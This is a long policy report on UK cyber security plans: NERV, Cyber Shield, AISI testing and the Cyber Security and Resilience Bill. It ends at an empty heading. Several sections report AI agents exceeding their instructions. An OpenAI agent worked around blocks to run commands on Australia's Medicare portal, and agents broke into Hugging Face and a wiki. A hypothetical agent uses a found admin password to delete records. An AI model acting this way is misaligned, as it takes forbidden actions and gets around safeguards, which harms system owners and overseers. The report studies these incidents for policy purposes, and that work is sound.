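The vulnerability-hunting centre that the Budget funded is the programme called NERV, short for National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability. It will use AI tools to identify vulnerabilities "across our critical infrastructure and the economy", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget. Martin reported that the centre will build on existing NCSC projects.

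NERV's task is harder than that of the government pilots because the NCSC does not own the systems. The NCSC can examine what a company's machines expose to the public internet, which may reveal an outdated remote access server, but it needs permission to read the company's private code or test its internal network. NERV will therefore probably cover the internet-facing systems of many organisations but the internal systems of only a few.

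The Treasury gave the centre the job of identifying vulnerabilities but did not mention repairing them. If NERV finds a flaw at a water company, the company will still have to fix it, and the NCSC has no power to make it do so. The centre could issue many alerts without making anybody safer, so how many flaws owners fix, and how soon, would be a better measure of its success.

NERV is at an early stage. In early November, Martin described it as the agency's next step and, as Stan noted, the Treasury had not said when the tools would be in use.

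### Cyber Shield

Finding weaknesses is only part of Cyber Shield's purpose. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) defines it as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". The idea is that people alone cannot respond in time when attackers use AI to do in minutes what used to take weeks. According to SecurityWeek, the NCSC said in July that it had not yet seen AI carry out every stage of an attack on a real system without human help, but it clearly expected this to happen.

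Jarvis outlined the idea of a national cyber shield in April, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. GCHQ's director previewed the project in a speech in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The same speech covered the National Cyber Defence Capability, so the two names very likely refer to one project.

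The design has "red" agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and "blue" agents, which defend. For example, a red agent might discover that an electricity company's old file server accepts a default password. If an intruder got in before anyone changed the password, a blue agent might detect the server copying thousands of files at night, disconnect it, and send a description of the intruder's methods to agents at other companies. Those agents could then check their own networks for the same signs.

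In July the NCSC listed six things that Cyber Shield would need. Its AI agents must be reliable and make decisions that people can understand. Each organisation must keep control of its own agents, while letting them communicate securely with agents elsewhere. Some agents would find and fix flaws on a scale that people could not manage, while others would share information in real time to contain intruders. Cyber Shield would also automatically scan the country's most important internet addresses and block websites and networks known to be malicious.

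The scanning overlaps with NERV's work, while the first phase of Cyber Shield will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The government seems to have split the July design in two and given NERV much of the search for weaknesses. It has not explained how the two programmes will work together.

The NCSC will supply the platform and information about threats. Security companies and open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use, will build the agents that work inside organisations. Of the £60 million for the first phase, £25 million is a challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators. The other £35 million has to cover everything else, including early work on a regulatory sandbox, where regulators let companies test new products under supervision. A sandbox could help because an agent might cut off a legitimate service, and operators may hesitate to use one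 without knowing how their regulator would react to that.

The NCSC will start with government and critical national infrastructure, and then move to products that it hopes will work commercially on a large scale. In May GCHQ named energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services as the sectors to protect, according to Digital Watch. Small manufacturers like those that suffered when Jaguar Land Rover stopped production are therefore unlikely to benefit soon.

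The NCSC has invited frontier AI companies, universities, infrastructure operators and security firms to join Cyber Shield as partners, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. The agency has said that Cyber Shield can work only with the AI companies' help. But it also wants Cyber Shield to be a "sovereign" capability, one that Britain controls, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. These aims conflict to some extent, because the leading models belong mainly to American companies, which could raise prices or withdraw access.

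The first pilot suggests a partial solution. If many models are about equally good at scanning code once the work is well organised, Cyber Shield could be built to let operators replace one model with another. The pilot did not test whether models are also about equally good at stopping a live attack, where speed and judgement may matter more.

### When finding outruns fixing

A flaw found by a model remains just as dangerous until someone acts on it. Suppose a department has 75 flaws, the pilots' average, and three engineers who can each check, repair and test two a week. They would need about three months to clear the list. If a new search each month found another 30, the list would grow, because the engineers can fix only about 26 a month.

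Evidence from 2026 shows delays at several points. In the government pilot, people could not check findings as fast as agents produced them. Software makers seem to be coping better. Richard Horne said in November that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. But every organisation that uses the software then has to install these updates, and the NCSC's casework shows that many are slow to do so.

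The government's own guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts much of this argument. It attributes the risk of attack mainly to weaknesses in systems and the inability to fix them quickly, and says publishing source code adds only modestly to the risk.

Repairs sped up under the government's monitoring service for website domains, which is some evidence that faster repair is possible. Previously, an error in a domain's records could go undetected for nearly two months, giving attackers time to send visitors to fake websites, according to Computing's *Government launches new cyber monitoring service as fix times cut by 84%*. Much of the improvement probably came from telling the right person promptly. Other repairs are unlikely to speed up as much, because correcting a domain record is usually a small job.

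Finding a flaw is useful even if nobody can repair it yet, because the owner can disconnect the machine, restrict who can reach it or watch it more closely. The value of searching also depends on whether attackers would find the same flaws. If a program has few serious flaws and similar models tend to find the same ones, each repair removes one that an attacker would probably have used. If there are so many flaws that each search finds different ones, repairing a few dozen makes little difference, and the money would be better spent on replacing the program. Data from the pilots on how often separate teams found the same flaw could help show which is the case, but officials have not published that figure.

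Searching without repairing can also make matters worse, because a central list of unfixed weaknesses in the country's power, water and health systems would be extremely valuable to a hostile state. NERV will need to protect its findings very well, and perhaps delete details once it has warned the system's owner.

### Whether organisations are ready

Funding AI tools will not help organisations that cannot use them. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of NERV and Cyber Shield depends on how well organisations implement them as well as on the technology. The NCSC has acknowledged that Cyber Shield faces "significant delivery challenges" and that many organisations do not follow the good practice in its own assessment framework.

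Some obstacles are basic. An agent cannot protect a server that is missing from the organisation's records and that the agent cannot access. Old industrial equipment may keep no record of who connected to it, so a blue agent has nothing to examine. Someone with the authority to act on an alert, for example by shutting down a pumping station's control system, also has to be available outside working hours. Central government is short of permanent cyber staff and may not always have such a person available.

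Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ told Infosecurity Magazine that the biggest challenge would be getting government, infrastructure operators and private companies to share information that others could trust and act on. A bank that has just discovered an intruder, for example, may not want its competitors to know. Luban also thought that security teams needed to adapt before AI attacks matured.

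The NCSC answers both doubts by saying that organisations must get ready now. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warns of a wave of patches that will deal with decades of neglected repairs. The agency advises organisations to install patches quickly, rely less on old systems, choose products designed to be secure, and use AI to find flaws and contain attacks. It tells them to invest in staff as well as tools because it believes AI makes skilled people faster.

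This advice is sound, and the first pilot supports the part about staff, since its best findings still relied heavily on human expertise. But the new money does little to help organisations follow the advice. According to the Cabinet Office, the Budget's cyber package was worth £154 million. NERV and Cyber Shield account for £130 million of that, and neither programme's announced purpose includes paying hospitals or councils to replace old systems.

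The NCSC wants agents to eventually make repairs as well. This would directly reduce the delay, but it would also remove the pause in which a person could notice that a fix is wrong. A faulty repair that spread automatically through several hospitals could shut down as many systems as an attack. Stan pointed out that the Treasury had not said how far the tools would act without human oversight.

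## Preparing for serious incidents caused by AI agents

Cyber Shield's agents could do damage by defending a network badly. Ministers are also preparing for agents that aren't meant for attack or defence but break into a system because it helps them finish another task. Of the work they announced on this danger in October, only AISI's testing of new models is known to be under way. Officials are still drafting incident response plans. The Budget has funded a new unit, but little is known about it, and the government has promised only to explore ways of checking developers' claims. Ministers have not confirmed that any of this work is part of the National Cyber Action Plan.

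### When nobody ordered the attack

A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital has chosen the victim and wants something from it. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions may use the same techniques even if its user asked only for a table of figures. Good security, such as patching servers, helps against both, but the two kinds of incident differ once the intruder is inside.

An incident caused by an AI agent can be harder to notice than a ransomware attack. A ransomware gang eventually reveals itself to demand payment, but an agent that has gone beyond its task makes no demand, and the person who set the task may look only at the finished answer. Each step can also seem harmless. An expert quoted by Scimex, a science news service, discussed an agent that had obtained credentials and moved through several systems. The expert said the danger developed over a sequence of actions and that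 no single output could capture it.

It is also harder to find out who is responsible. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent was at work but did not know which model was behind it, according to Scientific American. OpenAI identified itself as the source a week after Hugging Face's first public statement, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Until a developer comes forward, a government cannot rule out a hostile state and may accuse the wrong country. Even after the developer is known, responsibility may be divided between the company that trained the model, the business that connected it to other software and the customer who gave it the task. It was not divided this way in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI was testing its own agent.

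An AI agent can be easier to contain than a criminal, because a developer that runs the agent on its own computers can switch it off. But the developer has to know that something is wrong, and agents work fast. Hugging Face described many thousands of actions, spread over temporary computing environments and directed from control points that kept moving, so blocking one address would have achieved little. Some agents run on models that anyone can download, and there may be no company able to stop them. Narayan said in his October speech that the open distribution of capable models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

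Organisations that use AI agents can prepare for serious incidents themselves. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises them to monitor their agents, log each action and its outcome, and have a way to interrupt the agents.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

The breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how these difficulties combine. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model met repeated blocks and found a way around them.

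Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare.

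The portal lets the public request reports. The agent found that it could use the portal to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in.

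Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data consisted of aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The flaw was more serious than the harm it caused, because a criminal could also have exploited it. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

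The dates in the table come from Information Age, Albanese and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relies partly on Guardian reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach, during a review of past training and test runs that followed the Hugging Face attack |
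| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 19–20 September | Albanese and his office hear of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |

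Albanese's announcement came 98 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 55 days to record what had happened and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The government then took 14 days to tell the public. A strict rule on prompt disclosure would have eliminated most of the 29 days but none of the 55, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed. Its review covered billions of runs, which suggests that one bad run can easily go unnoticed.

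OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which describes the breach as a new kind of cyber incident. The company also promised money for Australia's cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

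Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review whether the government's procedures suited incidents of this kind. The signals directorate helped with a forensic investigation, and the government sought advice on whether anybody had committed an offence. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What a British response would need

A British department in the same position would need notice from the developer, which might hold the only evidence of the incident. Voluntary notice is unreliable. According to Fortune (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. British ministers are considering how to have near misses reported, but under the 2018 security rules only the operator of an essential service must report an incident, and only if it significantly disrupts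 that service. The rules would not require anyone to report a breach like the Medicare one, which disrupted nothing.

The warning must also reach somebody who understands it. OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to understand such systems, didn't hear the news until nine days after the email. In Britain the obvious recipient would be the NCSC, as long as it passed the message straight to AISI.

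Officials would then want the developer to stop the agent, preserve its records and search for other victims. OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia and supply evidence. A less willing company might refuse, and neither the NCSC nor AISI could force it to help. The criminal law may not help much either, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and here the person may have intended only to get a research report.

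Investigating a serious incident caused by an AI agent would require two kinds of expertise that seldom go together. A specialist in network intrusions can establish which files the agent opened. Someone who understands AI models has to work out why it opened them, and whether the same model would do so again in another organisation. To find out, they may have to give a copy of the agent the same task on an isolated network.

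### The October commitment

Narayan said in his written statement of 12 October that when an agent acts beyond its instructions, government must be able to establish what has gone wrong, contain the risks and support the people affected. But he committed only to drawing up plans, and said this work would continue over the following weeks and months. He did not say whether the NCSC, AISI or DCMS, which are all helping with the plans, would take charge in an emergency.

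According to the Cabinet Office, these incidents are treated separately because one could unfold faster and more widely than those governments are designed to handle. British emergency planning usually assigns each kind of crisis to one department. If thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same fault, were working in hospitals, banks and water companies, several departments would face the same problem within hours. Each might mistake it for a local failure until someone compared their reports.

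The commitment also concerns agents that "cause serious harm". The Medicare breach might not meet that standard, although it exposed weaknesses that could have allowed a worse incident. A useful plan would have to cover minor breaches too, at least so that officials can learn from them.

### The National Agentic Security Unit

The October Budget provided £40 million to set up the National Agentic Security Unit. Martin says only that it will deal with agents that act on their own, and there is no published account of where it will sit, how many people it will employ or when it will open. It may be the "specialist capability" that Narayan promised, since the two have much the same purpose, but the government has not said so.

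The unit's basic task is open to interpretation. It could investigate incidents, build tools to detect stray agents, or advise organisations that use agents. It is also unclear how long the £40 million must last. If the government spreads it over four years, as it will with the Budget's new money for AISI, the unit will have £10 million a year.

If the unit were housed in the NCSC, it would have access to an incident team and secret intelligence, which would help it work out whether a stray AI agent or a foreign spy had caused an incident. In AISI, it would work beside people who test the models and already know the companies. But AISI depends on those companies' goodwill, and they may be less open with it if it also houses the unit that investigates their mistakes.

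### How AISI gets to test new models

AISI's testing is the most established part of this work. The government wants AISI to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before a model's public release, while the developer can still correct them or hold the model back.

The arrangement is voluntary, and by Narayan's account, diplomacy rather than a legal right preserved it. The autumn talks ran from a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland to meetings at the United Nations in New York. He said their aim was to "retain access", which suggests that ministers thought they could lose it.

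The American government matters because most leading developers are American. Scientific American reported that the Trump administration had sought to restrict, on national security grounds, who could use AI models with strong cyber abilities. Such restrictions might prevent a company from showing AISI a model even if it were willing to.

Narayan gave no results from AISI's tests of Gemini 4 Argon, the Google model it was evaluating in October. He also did not say how much time AISI had to test the model, or what would happen if it found a serious danger. AISI cannot block a release, so it would have to persuade Google not to release the model.

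A more basic limitation of testing before release is that it can come too late. The agents that broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were doing internal work for OpenAI, so a check shortly before a product goes on sale might not have prevented either incident. To reduce that risk, AISI would need to see models while developers are still training them and examine how well companies confine them during tests, but ministers have spoken only of access before release.

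Testers could give an agent an ordinary research task on a simulated network, put a locked page in its way, and record whether it stops, asks for help or looks for a way in. This would reveal more than asking a model whether it would hack a government website, since its answer is a poor guide to what it will do when a website blocks its request. Testers would need to repeat the test many times with different tools and obstacles, because an agent that behaves well in a hundred runs may still misbehave in the next thousand.

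The Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, which Martin reported would cover four years, an average of £30 million a year. HM Treasury said the money would support testing, research and the development of technical standards. It should help AISI employ specialists and pay for computing, but AISI cannot use it to obtain access that a company refuses to give. The government also depends on some of these companies for other work. The same package includes an AI laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in model credits. That may encourage cooperation, but it also gives ministers a reason to avoid disputes with the companies.

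### Checking what developers claim

Testing shows how a model behaves during the tests, but not whether the developer later changed it, left a worrying result out of its report, or kept running a system it had promised to pause. Verification means trying to check these things without relying on the developer's word.

Suppose a company says it has stopped training a model. Inspectors could read its records, but the company writes those itself. They could instead use equipment in the data centre that measures how hard the chips are working, or chips that produce a tamper-resistant record of the jobs they run. Ideally, inspectors could confirm that training had stopped without seeing the model, which is a valuable trade secret. Narayan hopes British experience in designing hardware will help with this.

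The same approach could be useful after an incident. Australia's investigators could examine Services Australia's server, but they relied largely on OpenAI for information about the rest of the agent's run. A log that the company could not secretly alter would let officials check how the agent chose its targets and which other systems it tried.

It is difficult to make the equipment tamper-resistant and to persuade companies to install it, mostly in data centres outside Britain. Verification can also confirm only the specific claim being made. A developer might prove that it ran every test it promised, but those tests might still have missed the dangerous behaviour.

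The government has so far offered no budget, equipment or legal requirement for verification, but work on standards had begun by October. Narayan said in his speech that the government would publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where it wanted progress, and that AISI would play a significant part in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. Inspectors will need such standards, because a claim that a model has passed "rigorous" tests means little until developers and governments agree on what the tests must include.

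## The laws on cyber security that accompany the plan

Ministers can use an action plan to commit themselves to dates and budgets, but they need legislation to bind private firms, for example to make them report attacks or to fine them for neglecting their servers. Until Parliament passes such laws, most of what ministers ask of business under the plan will be voluntary, like the Cyber Resilience Pledge.

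The proposed laws are at very different stages, and only the ransomware measures are officially part of the plan.

| Proposal | Stage on 6 December 2026 | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Close to the end of its passage through Parliament | Separate law, not officially part of it |
| AI additions to the Bill | Government amendment of 19 October, with details to follow in regulations | Announced alongside it |
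| Ban on some ransom payments; compulsory reporting of attacks | Promised for a National Security Bill in 2027 | Officially part of it |
| Licensing of other ransom payments | An earlier proposal that ministers have not named as part of the plan | Unconfirmed |
| Reform of the Computer Misuse Act | Promised for the same National Security Bill | Unconfirmed |
| Liability for cyber breaches | Consultation due in 2027 | Announced in the Budget, unconfirmed |

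### Who the Bill covers

The Bill amends the 2018 Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, which set security rules for operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and for online marketplaces, search engines and cloud companies. In February, a minister told MPs that the Bill adds data centres, large load controllers, managed service providers and critical suppliers, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026).

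Data centres would count as essential services under the Bill as introduced if they had a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if the owner uses the centre only for its own computing. The rules would also apply to a centre's power supply, cooling and physical security, according to *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. For large load controllers, which are companies that remotely control customers' electrical equipment, such as car chargers, the threshold is 300 megawatts, roughly the demand of 43,000 home chargers at full power. An attacker who switched that many on or off together could disturb the electricity grid.

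A managed service provider runs other organisations' IT. Its staff can often log in to hundreds of customers' networks, and so can an intruder who steals their passwords. The Bill covers medium-sized and large providers, including firms based abroad that provide the service in Britain.

Small companies can come under the Bill only if a regulator designates them as critical suppliers. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026) records Narayan telling MPs that size is "not a complete or perfect proxy" for risk. To designate a company, the regulator must conclude that an attack on the company's systems could disrupt an essential or digital service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The usual example is Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals. According to Westminster Brief,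 a minister told the Commons that the attack on Synnovis had stopped blood transfusions in the city and affected thousands of patients.

The Bill would not have covered Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer or the Co-op. Narayan defended this in committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. He said the law should deal with immediate threats to daily life, such as threats to power, water and the health service, where people have little or no alternative. For other businesses the government preferred persuasion to "unnecessary burdens". This argument is reasonable for one supermarket, whose customers can shop elsewhere, but weaker for the small manufacturers that had no other buyer when Jaguar Land Rover stopped production. MPs also asked why the Bill left out the food sector, and Narayan had to write to them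 in July to explain.

### Duties, deadlines and fines

Covered organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage the risks to their systems, which leaves room for judgement. A hospital whose scanner runs on unsupported software, for example, might comply by disconnecting the scanner from the internet instead of replacing it. A government code of practice will give guidance, and 12 regulators will apply the rules, each in its own sector. They will need staff who can judge whether such compromises are reasonable. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a briefing from the aerospace and defence trade association ADS, notes that the Bill would let regulators recover the full cost of this work. ADS expected the technology secretary to keep the regulators consistent, but Burnham has since abolished that minister's department.

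The Bill also extends mandatory reporting to significant incidents that affect a system's security, even if the service keeps running, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The 2018 rules use a test of significant disruption, so they may not cover a spy who has quietly read a power company's files for months. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that in August the government widened the reporting test again by adding to the kinds of compromised data that organisations must consider.

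An organisation would have to notify the regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of an incident. This first notice would need to identify only the organisation, the service and the incident, but a fuller report to both bodies would be due within 72 hours. Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, and tell them.

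Criminals could imitate those warnings, since a real one may also ask people to change their passwords. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email software, 46% of British adults said they had doubted whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the subject, but its advice to set up a trusted channel before an attack is sensible.

The Bill as introduced caps fines for serious breaches of these rules at £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and fines for lesser breaches at £10 million or 2%. The 2018 limit is £17 million for a company of any size, so the Bill raises the maximum fine only for businesses with a turnover above £425 million.

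A fine is an awkward penalty for a hospital trust because the money comes out of patient care. Peers have also discussed making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. This would give a chief executive a stronger reason to act, but it might also discourage able people from running organisations with old and badly neglected systems.

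### What ministers could order

Clause 43 would let ministers give a regulated organisation a direct order on grounds of national security. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of its turnover. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, one MP on the committee accepted the power but objected to how freely ministers could use it, because they could withhold their reasons or skip consultation on national security grounds, and an order might interrupt a company's business at great expense. The case for secrecy is that an explanation could reveal what GCHQ knows about an attacker. Amendments that Lloyd tabled in August still describe the orders broadly, as suited to "particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

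Ministers could also order regulators to act, for example by issuing an urgent warning to their sector. They could not give such orders to other government departments or the devolved governments, and would have to negotiate with them instead (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*).

In late August the government proposed letting ministers order providers of essential services to stop using technology from a company they considered a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) linked the change to a rise in attacks that reach their victims through suppliers. Removing equipment can cost far more than refusing to buy it, so the burden on operators would depend heavily on how long they had to comply.

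The Bill would let ministers change, by regulation, how much consultation and parliamentary scrutiny the code of practice must go through. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to remove that power, in response to a recommendation from the Lords committee that examines such powers (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, 2026). He called it a "probing" amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain a provision and do not usually put to a vote.

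### The Bill's progress

The government introduced the Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, and MPs passed it on 16 June 2026. The Lords debated its principles on 14 July and began detailed work on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's official record of its stages, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November. Business Quarter reported that the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December. The Bill cannot become law until both Houses agree on its wording, so it may pass between them more than once.

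One of the remaining disagreements is probably about the government's own systems. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office promised an amendment about reviewing whether the rules should cover government services, and at this stage Parliament normally accepts new amendments only on points still in dispute.

After the King approves the Bill, its provisions will come into force in phases. Martin reported that enforcement is not expected until 2028, ten years after the rules it updates. Before then, ministers must write the detailed regulations and regulators must decide which suppliers are critical. The Bill's core provisions were ready in 2022, before AI agents were a practical concern, which helps explain why the AI provisions came so late.

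### The AI changes

In October Narayan named three subjects that the government was considering for the Bill and the wider rules.

The first was near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Airlines report these because the next crew to meet the same fault may be less lucky. The second was risk that spreads across organisations through AI. If hundreds of companies rely on one AI model, a single fault can affect them all, even if each company's own precautions look adequate. The third was loss of control, by which the Cabinet Office means AI that evades human oversight. An agent that deleted the record of its actions, or kept working after someone told it to stop, would be a fairly clear case.

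On 19 October, the government tabled an amendment. Its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. The government also proposed that only foreign partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance could receive information under the Bill.

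In an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) described the same amendment as a much larger step. Smith wrote that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier.

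The two descriptions are compatible. After an agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the developer held most of the evidence, and a government trying to understand such an incident may need a legal right to see it. But the power to demand evidence after a break-in is narrower than the power to inspect a developer at any time, and the regulations will have to define the limits of ministers' powers.

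Smith's other objections were about timing and access. The government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, with a debate due the following Monday. MPs could debate it again on 24 November, although such debates are usually short. Smith also feared that developers would delay releasing models in Britain, which has no general-purpose model developer of its own and needs foreign models to find flaws in its software. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Those delays came before the new clause, so they show that access can suffer but not how much further the clause would reduce it.

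The government has replied that it will settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out any measures. This is a weaker safeguard than putting the details in the Bill, because Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations, not amend them. The Lords seldom reject government amendments, so the clause is probably now in the Bill.

Some parliamentarians wanted to go further. In June the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" for a minister to shut down data centres, or AI systems used in them, in an emergency. The campaign group ControlAI published the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*. Peers renewed the call for an AI "kill switch" in September, when ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. The obvious weakness is that a British minister cannot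 shut down data centres abroad. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the related argument that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

### A near miss at a hospital supplier

A hypothetical company with 40 staff runs the software that six hospitals use to match donated blood to patients. The company asks an AI agent to list duplicate records. The agent is not allowed to change anything, but it finds an administrator's password in an old file, logs in with it and starts deleting records, including some that are not duplicates. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, an engineer notices and stops it after four minutes, then restores the records from a backup. The hospitals never lose the service, and no patient is harmed.

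Under the 2018 rules, nobody has to report this. The rules cover the hospitals, but their service continued normally. They do not cover the supplier. (Data protection law might require a separate report if losing the records had put patients at risk.)

The supplier is too small to count as a managed service provider under the Bill, so it would have duties only if a regulator had already designated it as a critical supplier. It would be a strong candidate because six hospitals rely on it for blood, but the regulator would first have to know that it exists. Later regulations will set many of the details.

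Even then, the supplier might not have to report. The Bill's definition of an "incident" includes events that are merely capable of doing harm, but most organisations must report an incident only if its effect was significant or is likely to be. Four minutes of deletions, all reversed, would probably not meet that test. Data centres must also report incidents that "could have had" a significant impact, so a data centre might have to report a similar near miss when the blood company would not.

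Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative peer and former security minister, tabled amendments that would have removed this difference by narrowing the rules. According to amendment papers published by UK Parliament, one would have limited "incident" to events likely to do harm, and another would have deleted "could have had" from the test for data centres. Almost any malicious email could do harm, so under broader rules regulators may receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. But a test based on likely harm would exclude many near misses, including some that other organisations could learn the most from.

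In February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed a more selective rule. His amendment would have made organisations consider whether an incident involved a kind of AI failure new to their sector, even if somebody had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This would fit the blood company well, provided the company was covered, but would leave out the malicious emails because they are not new.

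| Rules | Must the supplier report? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 rules | No | The supplier is not covered, and nothing disrupted the hospitals |
| The Bill without AI changes | Probably not | It must be a designated critical supplier, and the effect was small |
| The Bill with near-miss reporting | Possibly | The regulations must cover small suppliers and define a near miss |

If the event were reportable under the Bill's normal deadlines, the first notice would be due by 2 a.m. on Wednesday and the full report by 2 a.m. on Friday. A useful report would state the agent's task, where it found the password and why the alert came only after it had started deleting. The regulator could then warn other companies that use the same agent, so near-miss reporting might also reduce the risks that AI creates across organisations.

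It is less clear whether this was a loss of control. The agent ignored a limit on what it was allowed to do, but it stopped as soon as the engineer intervened. A definition limited to agents that resist being stopped would exclude this case, while one that covered every breach of permissions would include many minor faults.

The hospitals might not hear about the event either. Even if the supplier were large enough for the customer-notification rule to apply, it would have to tell only customers the incident had probably harmed, and in this case there were none.

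### The ransomware rules

The ransomware measures in the plan have changed since 2024, when Rishi Sunak's government was about to consult on them and then called an election. Martin lists the 2024 proposals as compulsory reporting for all victims, a licensing system for ransom payments, and a ban on payments by operators of critical infrastructure. The ban now also covers public bodies, and the reporting duty now applies only to medium and large organisations.

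A ban on ransom payments could leave a hospital or water company with no quick way to recover if criminals have destroyed its backups. The government argues that gangs attack because victims pay, so a ban should remove the motive. That may work against gangs that choose their victims carefully, but it is less likely to stop gangs that break into any system they can and only later learn whose it is, or states that want disruption more than money. Even without a ban, paying is unreliable, because the criminals may supply a key that does not work or keep the stolen data.

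Compulsory reporting gives victims more paperwork in the middle of a crisis. Ministers have accepted part of that objection by exempting small organisations, but this means they will know less about attacks on the businesses with the weakest defences. Some organisations may also have to report the same attack twice. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is also meant to give the government better information about attacks, including ransom attacks, according to SCL's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill introduced to parliament*, an article from a society for technology lawyers. A single form for both laws would reduce the duplication.

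Licensing would require victims outside the ban to get permission before paying. Officials could refuse if the money might reach a sanctioned gang, and would learn about payments that companies now keep secret. But criminals often set deadlines of a few days, so the government would need staff who could decide at any hour. It would also have to defend approving payments to criminals. Ministers have not said how they would deal with either problem, and licensing is not one of the two ransomware measures they have named for the plan.

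### Reform of the Computer Misuse Act

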